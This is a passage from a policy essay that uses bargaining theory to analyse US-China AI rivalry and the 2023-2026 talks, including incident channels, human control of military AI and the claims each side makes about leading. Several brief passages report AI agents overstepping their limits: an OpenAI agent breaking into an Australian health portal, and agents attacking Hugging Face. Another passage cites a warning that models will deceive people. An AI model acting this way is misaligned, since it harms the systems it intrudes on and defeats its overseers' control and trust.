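The commitment problem can also lead to an attack before anyone has won. Suppose A is about to gain a dominant lead, and a war now would be worth 0.3 of the prize to each side. A can hand over concessions worth 0.2 before it becomes dominant, and it promises another 0.2 afterwards. B would accept the combined 0.4 if it believed the promise. But A will later be able to keep everything else, so B can count on only 0.2. That is less than the 0.3 it expects from war, so B attacks even though the two sides agree on every fact.

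Reliable information could even make this kind of war more likely. If B had been unsure whether A was close to a breakthrough, it might have waited. Patell and Guest note that scholars' estimates of the likelihood of preventive conflict vary widely.

The danger depends on how completely the winner would dominate. Fearon thinks nuclear weapons would still protect the loser. If he is right, and they let B keep just 0.15 of the prize after A had won, B could count on 0.35 in total and would have no reason to attack. Fearon also thinks a decisive military advantage is too unlikely to justify preemptive strikes.

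But as Mueller points out in his essay in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, B will act on its beliefs about dominance, which could be wrong. He considers three ways a state could prevent an attack: harden or hide its AI facilities, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival through openness and shared technology. Retaliation is a weak threat against sabotage, cyberattacks or assassinations, because the victim may be unable to prove who was responsible. Hiding facilities would make them harder to attack, but would also make it harder for the two sides to reach a shared estimate.

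### Could a future winner bind itself?

Patell and Guest examine reassurance in the most detail. They use "restraint" differently, to mean that the United States would build powerful AI but not use it to threaten other countries' survival. Public promises and advance payments are weak evidence of peaceful intentions, so Patell and Guest also look for measures that would make later aggression difficult or impossible.

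One idea is to limit the AI systems themselves. Developers could leave out the abilities needed to design decisive weapons, or train the systems to refuse such work. They could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how a system should behave. But developers can't yet make their systems refuse reliably, and even if they could, a rival would find it hard to confirm. A system without obvious military abilities could still do research that led to new weapons, or help build a successor without the limits. A guarantee that lasted through many generations of AI would also make later systems harder to correct, and researchers often consider the ability to correct a system's goals essential for preventing accidents.

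Changes to American law and military procedure would be easier to make. Congress could insist on being consulted before any first strike, including one that used no human forces, and could close gaps in the rules on reporting covert action. The Pentagon could stop withholding information about secret AI weapons from most members of Congress who oversee defence. These changes would make it harder for a president to act alone, but wouldn't stop a president and Congress who agreed to attack. New rules on AI weapons could also alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons were nearly ready.

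The more speculative proposals would put American assets at risk. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. This would avoid having to decide when to return a deposit, though a dominant United States might try to take the chips by force. Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that could fire only in response to aggression, and systems that would destroy or lock important American assets if the United States struck first. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today, and they don't claim that it should.

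They conclude that credible reassurance would be very difficult if everyone were certain that the United States would gain overwhelming power, and easier if rivals were less certain. Suppose a rival sees a 50 percent chance that such power is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then use it against the rival. The rival would put the overall danger at 12.5 percent. If reassurance cut the third chance to 25 percent, the danger would fall to about 6 percent, which might be enough to prevent an attack. But if the rival learned that overwhelming power was possible and that the United States was certain to get it, the danger would be 25 percent even after the reassurance.

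None of these measures would reduce the risk of losing control of AI. They might persuade a rival not to attack, and perhaps to race less desperately, but the United States would still be building the technology.

### Is a shared estimate necessary?

A shared estimate of the danger is neither necessary nor sufficient for restraint. With D at 1, the two states in the example agree about everything and still race. With D at 4, they may race because neither trusts the other to pause. Even when they are afraid enough to keep a pause, a deal that relies on the winner's later generosity can fail.

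Two optimistic states can also keep a pause, but their optimism makes it more fragile. Suppose each thinks it would have a 0.65 chance of winning if both raced. A mutual pause is still stable once D is above 2, because that threshold depends on the gain from racing alone, and in the example a state that races alone is sure to win anyway. But optimism makes mutual racing more attractive and raises the upper threshold from 7 to 9.4. With D at 4, each state will now pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 47 percent likely to pause, up from 33 percent.

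Agreement can make things worse if the two sides agree on the wrong answer. Suppose one government puts D at 8 and the other puts it at 1. The fearful government pauses and the confident one races, so the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent. If the fearful government adopted its rival's estimate, both would race and the chance would rise to 20 percent. Both would pause if the confident government adopted the higher estimate instead.

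## What the United States and China have said and done

The United States and China held their first official talks on the dangers of AI in May 2024. By early December 2026 they had also agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, started a dialogue on AI and promised to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. These steps aren't restraint, because they don't limit the AI systems either country may build. Mutual optimism might explain why the two governments have gone no further, but their public statements are weak evidence of what they believe.

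### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks about AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva six months later. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes. The Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical problem and soon turned to American export controls, which Beijing sees as an attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally view any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

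Chinese state television gives a blander account. According to CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), the two sides discussed AI's risks and global governance. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing had been more specific before the talks. According to the summary in *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, a translation of their article by the American think tank CSIS, they expected most from subjects such as AI's effects on society and its use against crime and terrorism. Loss of control is not among the subjects in that summary, which is consistent with the American account.

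The Chinese response at Geneva is hard to interpret. Officials who thought loss of control very unlikely would have had little reason to discuss limits, but officials who feared it and suspected a trap might have said the same things. The Chinese officials may also have brought up export controls as a condition for agreeing to limits, since access to advanced chips is one of the things the two countries could trade in a deal.

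In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan saw this as proof that the two countries could achieve something on AI. But the agreement required little of either side, because even a government that is certain it will win the AI race doesn't want a machine to launch its missiles. The two presidents could therefore agree without settling who was ahead or how dangerous advanced AI might be.

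Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue but found it not particularly interested. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI for two years, as the Tsinghua scholar Xiao (2026) pointed out in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*.

### Alarm over Claude Mythos

The US government's attitude changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model that could break into the computer systems of governments, banks and health services. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm about Mythos in both capitals had led to quiet discussions of an emergency channel. When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI.

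Mythos might have alarmed Chinese officials because it was dangerous, or because an American company had built it. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, said Mythos impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". People who despair of catching up think they are less likely to win than they did before, but they don't necessarily think a catastrophe is more likely.

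The difference matters because greater fear on both sides would lower both minimum demands, whereas a new American lead might only shift confidence from one side to the other. Suppose Mythos raised the United States' estimate of its own chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.8 and lowered China's estimate of its own chance from 0.6 to 0.5. If racing costs each side 0.05 and carries no risk of catastrophe, their minimum demands would still add up to 1.20.

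Mythos also caused alarm mainly because hackers could use it. A government could be very worried about AI-enabled hacking and still expect its engineers to keep advanced AI under control.

### The September agreement

Officials held the first session of the new dialogue in September 2026, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on the emergency channel in his meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington.

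Trump publicly rejected new limits. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China did too. But The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the summit. Trump said afterwards that the United States would not put on the brakes, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

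The White House then announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the announcement doesn't define "incident". Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said that the dialogue must not drift toward global governance.

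Even a simple channel would take work to set up. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. An incident described by CCTV News shows why company reporting matters. In June, an OpenAI agent collecting Australian medical data broke into a government health portal. OpenAI didn't notice until August and told Australia only on 10 September. If the portal had been Chinese, Washington could not have warned Beijing until OpenAI told Washington.

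A working channel could help prevent a war by making a government less likely to mistake a runaway American or Chinese system for a deliberate attack. But both countries would still be free to race, and by making the race safer, the channel could in principle make restraint harder to agree on. If D is zero and the two governments with chances of 0.7 and 0.6 put the chance of catastrophe at 0.17, their demands add up to 0.98 and they can settle. If the channel cut that chance to 0.14, their demands would add up to 1.02 and they could not.

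It isn't clear whether the channel exists yet. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, told CCTV News in early October that he understood it had begun operating. In November, VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reported that Bessent had described plans for the channel without saying whether it was working.

### The November meeting in Shenzhen

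Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, China. Bessent had told a New York audience that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips.

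Bessent said on 20 November that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, the most specific result of the talks. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. In the Chinese account, relayed by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance.

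Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, two months after he had ruled them out. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details about the guardrails or when the two countries would negotiate them. It adds that he was under pressure at home over technology outages that had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, so his change of tone may have had little to do with China.

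The next exchange in the official dialogue was due in November, but The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. In early December the status of both the dialogue and the channel was unclear. Trump and Xi were then days away from their fourth meeting of the year, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported.

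### What each side says about winning

Trump says that the United States is leading in AI and China is second. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (Global Times, 2026) quotes him telling reporters after the Shenzhen meeting, "Whoever wins SI wins." "SI" is short for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports Bessent saying that the United States was obviously ahead and had to stay there. Both men would have reason to claim a lead whether or not they were sure of it.

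Even Americans who want to slow AI development hope to keep their country's lead. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to pace the development of the most capable AI while the United States kept its lead. The Free Press Journal reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, quickly backed him, and that both men later said their companies had slowed down in recent months. Amodei has since proposed a legal speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors. An agreement that preserved an American lead would in effect give the United States more than half the prize, and China would have to accept that it was behind.

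Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that China accepts this. According to VOA, he told a panel that the United States has an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the two countries could achieve.

McGuire's point holds even if China doesn't expect to win, as long as China thinks its chance of winning is much higher than the United States thinks it is.

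Some Chinese experts also appear pessimistic. Remler told the Los Angeles Times that the leaders of top Chinese laboratories had complained openly about their shortage of computing power, and that some had said they might never catch up. These admissions are more believable than boasts, but a laboratory that wants chips or government money has a reason to sound desperate. The newspaper also describes Beijing as repeatedly claiming to be behind to win concessions, as Washington now thinks it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. In the bargaining model, countries usually bluff by exaggerating their strength, but one that expects special treatment for being weak may understate it.

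China might also think it can win a different race. Scott Kennedy, an expert on the Chinese economy, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see several races and care most about spreading AI through manufacturing, robotics and other industries. If Kennedy is right, China can admit that the United States leads in AI models and still expect to come out ahead. Remler doubted China's claims that it isn't interested in AGI, and thought China had fallen behind because it lacked the means to keep up.

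Actions are better evidence than speeches because they involve giving something up. The United States forgoes chip sales to restrict China's access, which suggests that officials fear China could close the gap without the restrictions. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can legally buy, while they tried to build their own. If he is right, China may be accepting slower progress now in return for independence later, which makes more sense if it expects a long race. But it might just fear that Washington will cut off the supply.

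Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's belief in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve discussions. This is consistent with the argument about mutual optimism, because the discussions haven't required him to give up the lead. Bessent said that the understanding on military decisions had nothing to do with competition. Chan thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

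### What each side says about control

Prominent Chinese scientists disagree in public about how dangerous AI is. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued for putting safety first in a February 2026 interview in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). He had earlier told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects several such warnings, including one from the computer scientist Andrew Yao that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. MIRI, an American institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, was looking for encouraging statements, so its collection can't show how common they are.

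Other Chinese experts rejected the American calls to slow down. The Free Press Journal reports that Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that AI is an engineering system built by humans, not an uncontrollable natural force. He didn't want powerful people with vested interests to set its pace. A rival has reason to suspect such interests when a warning comes from the side in the lead.

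Nobody at the forum spoke for the Chinese government, and there is little public evidence of what its leaders privately think. The Americans who dealt with them disagree with each other about this. Sullivan thinks Chinese officials really did find loss of control abstract because they cared less about AGI. Remler doubts they were as ignorant of the danger as they claimed.

Trump calls AI "almost completely good" but says it has some bad elements that people must watch. Bessent worries more about Chinese systems than American ones. He called the Chinese models that hackers use dangerous and said the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead. A government that trusts its own controls but not its rival's has more reason both to want an enforceable pact and to race until it gets one, but in public Bessent has argued only for staying ahead.

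The two governments may also mean different things by loss of control. The Chinese analyst Liu Chong has proposed a shared vocabulary of risk, which could help. In the English version of the essay, on the Tsinghua CISS website, Xiao suggests that the dialogue could sort risks into misuse by people outside government, malfunctions, and wider harm to society. Gong wants the two countries to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

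Common definitions would show whether the governments really disagree, but they wouldn't settle any disagreement. Two officials could agree on what a catastrophe is while one puts its probability at 1 percent and the other at 25 percent.

### Why the talks began and why they produced so little

Greater alarm, distrust, and trade politics could each explain part of what happened.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
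|---|---|---|
| Alarm brought the two estimates of the danger closer | Talks follow frightening events, and as fear grows they turn to limits on development | Fear grows but neither government offers to limit anything |
| Distrust and commitment problems kept the results small | Governments propose limits, then disagree about inspections or enforcement | Nobody proposes limits, or deals that need little trust stall too |
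| Trade and summit politics set the timing | Announcements come when leaders meet, and little happens in between | The channel works between summits and survives a trade dispute |

Alarm best explains why AI returned to the agenda in 2026. Trade politics alone can't explain the change, because the United States and China had made trade commitments in 2025 without starting an AI dialogue. Officials gave Mythos as the reason. Chinese experts had also become more willing to discuss runaway AI. In May, one expert cited in the newsletter aisafetychina listed loss of control over autonomous systems among the subjects for the talks. Xiao saw the two countries starting to agree that AI safety is important.

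But the two governments can agree that safety is important without agreeing on how great the danger is. Two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Trump said he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. Gao and Gong were still arguing against a slowdown in December. If alarm has brought the two governments' estimates of the risk of catastrophe closer together, both estimates may be too low to make either government want to stop.

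There is distrust between the two countries. The expert in aisafetychina also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI and scientific exchange, which is close to what Sullivan meant by a trap. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials valued the talks partly because they would reveal China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials who read this would have good reason to say little in the talks.

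It is harder to show that distrust kept the results small. The 1963 negotiations on nuclear testing ran into trouble over the number of inspections, after both governments had said they wanted a ban. The AI talks haven't reached that stage. The Shenzhen meeting was also disappointing on trade, where what each side is hiding matters much less. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the first accounts of the meeting didn't give a starting date for tariff cuts the two countries had already negotiated.

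Trade and summit politics explain the timing well. Every agreement on AI since 2023 has come from a meeting between the two presidents, and Bessent has handled AI alongside tariffs and farm exports. Xi also has a reason to please Trump that is unrelated to AI safety. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in The Straits Times, described Trump as Xi's best option for stopping further export controls. China gives up little by offering to cooperate on AI safety, and the offer may help keep relations friendly.

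The trade truce is due to expire on 10 January 2027. If it does and the two governments still report AI incidents to each other, that will show they want the reporting channel even without the truce. But it would reveal little about whether they would accept restraint. As far as is publicly known, neither government has offered the other a cap or a pause, so neither has had to refuse one. Low fear of a catastrophe, high hopes of winning and distrust could each explain the lack of offers.
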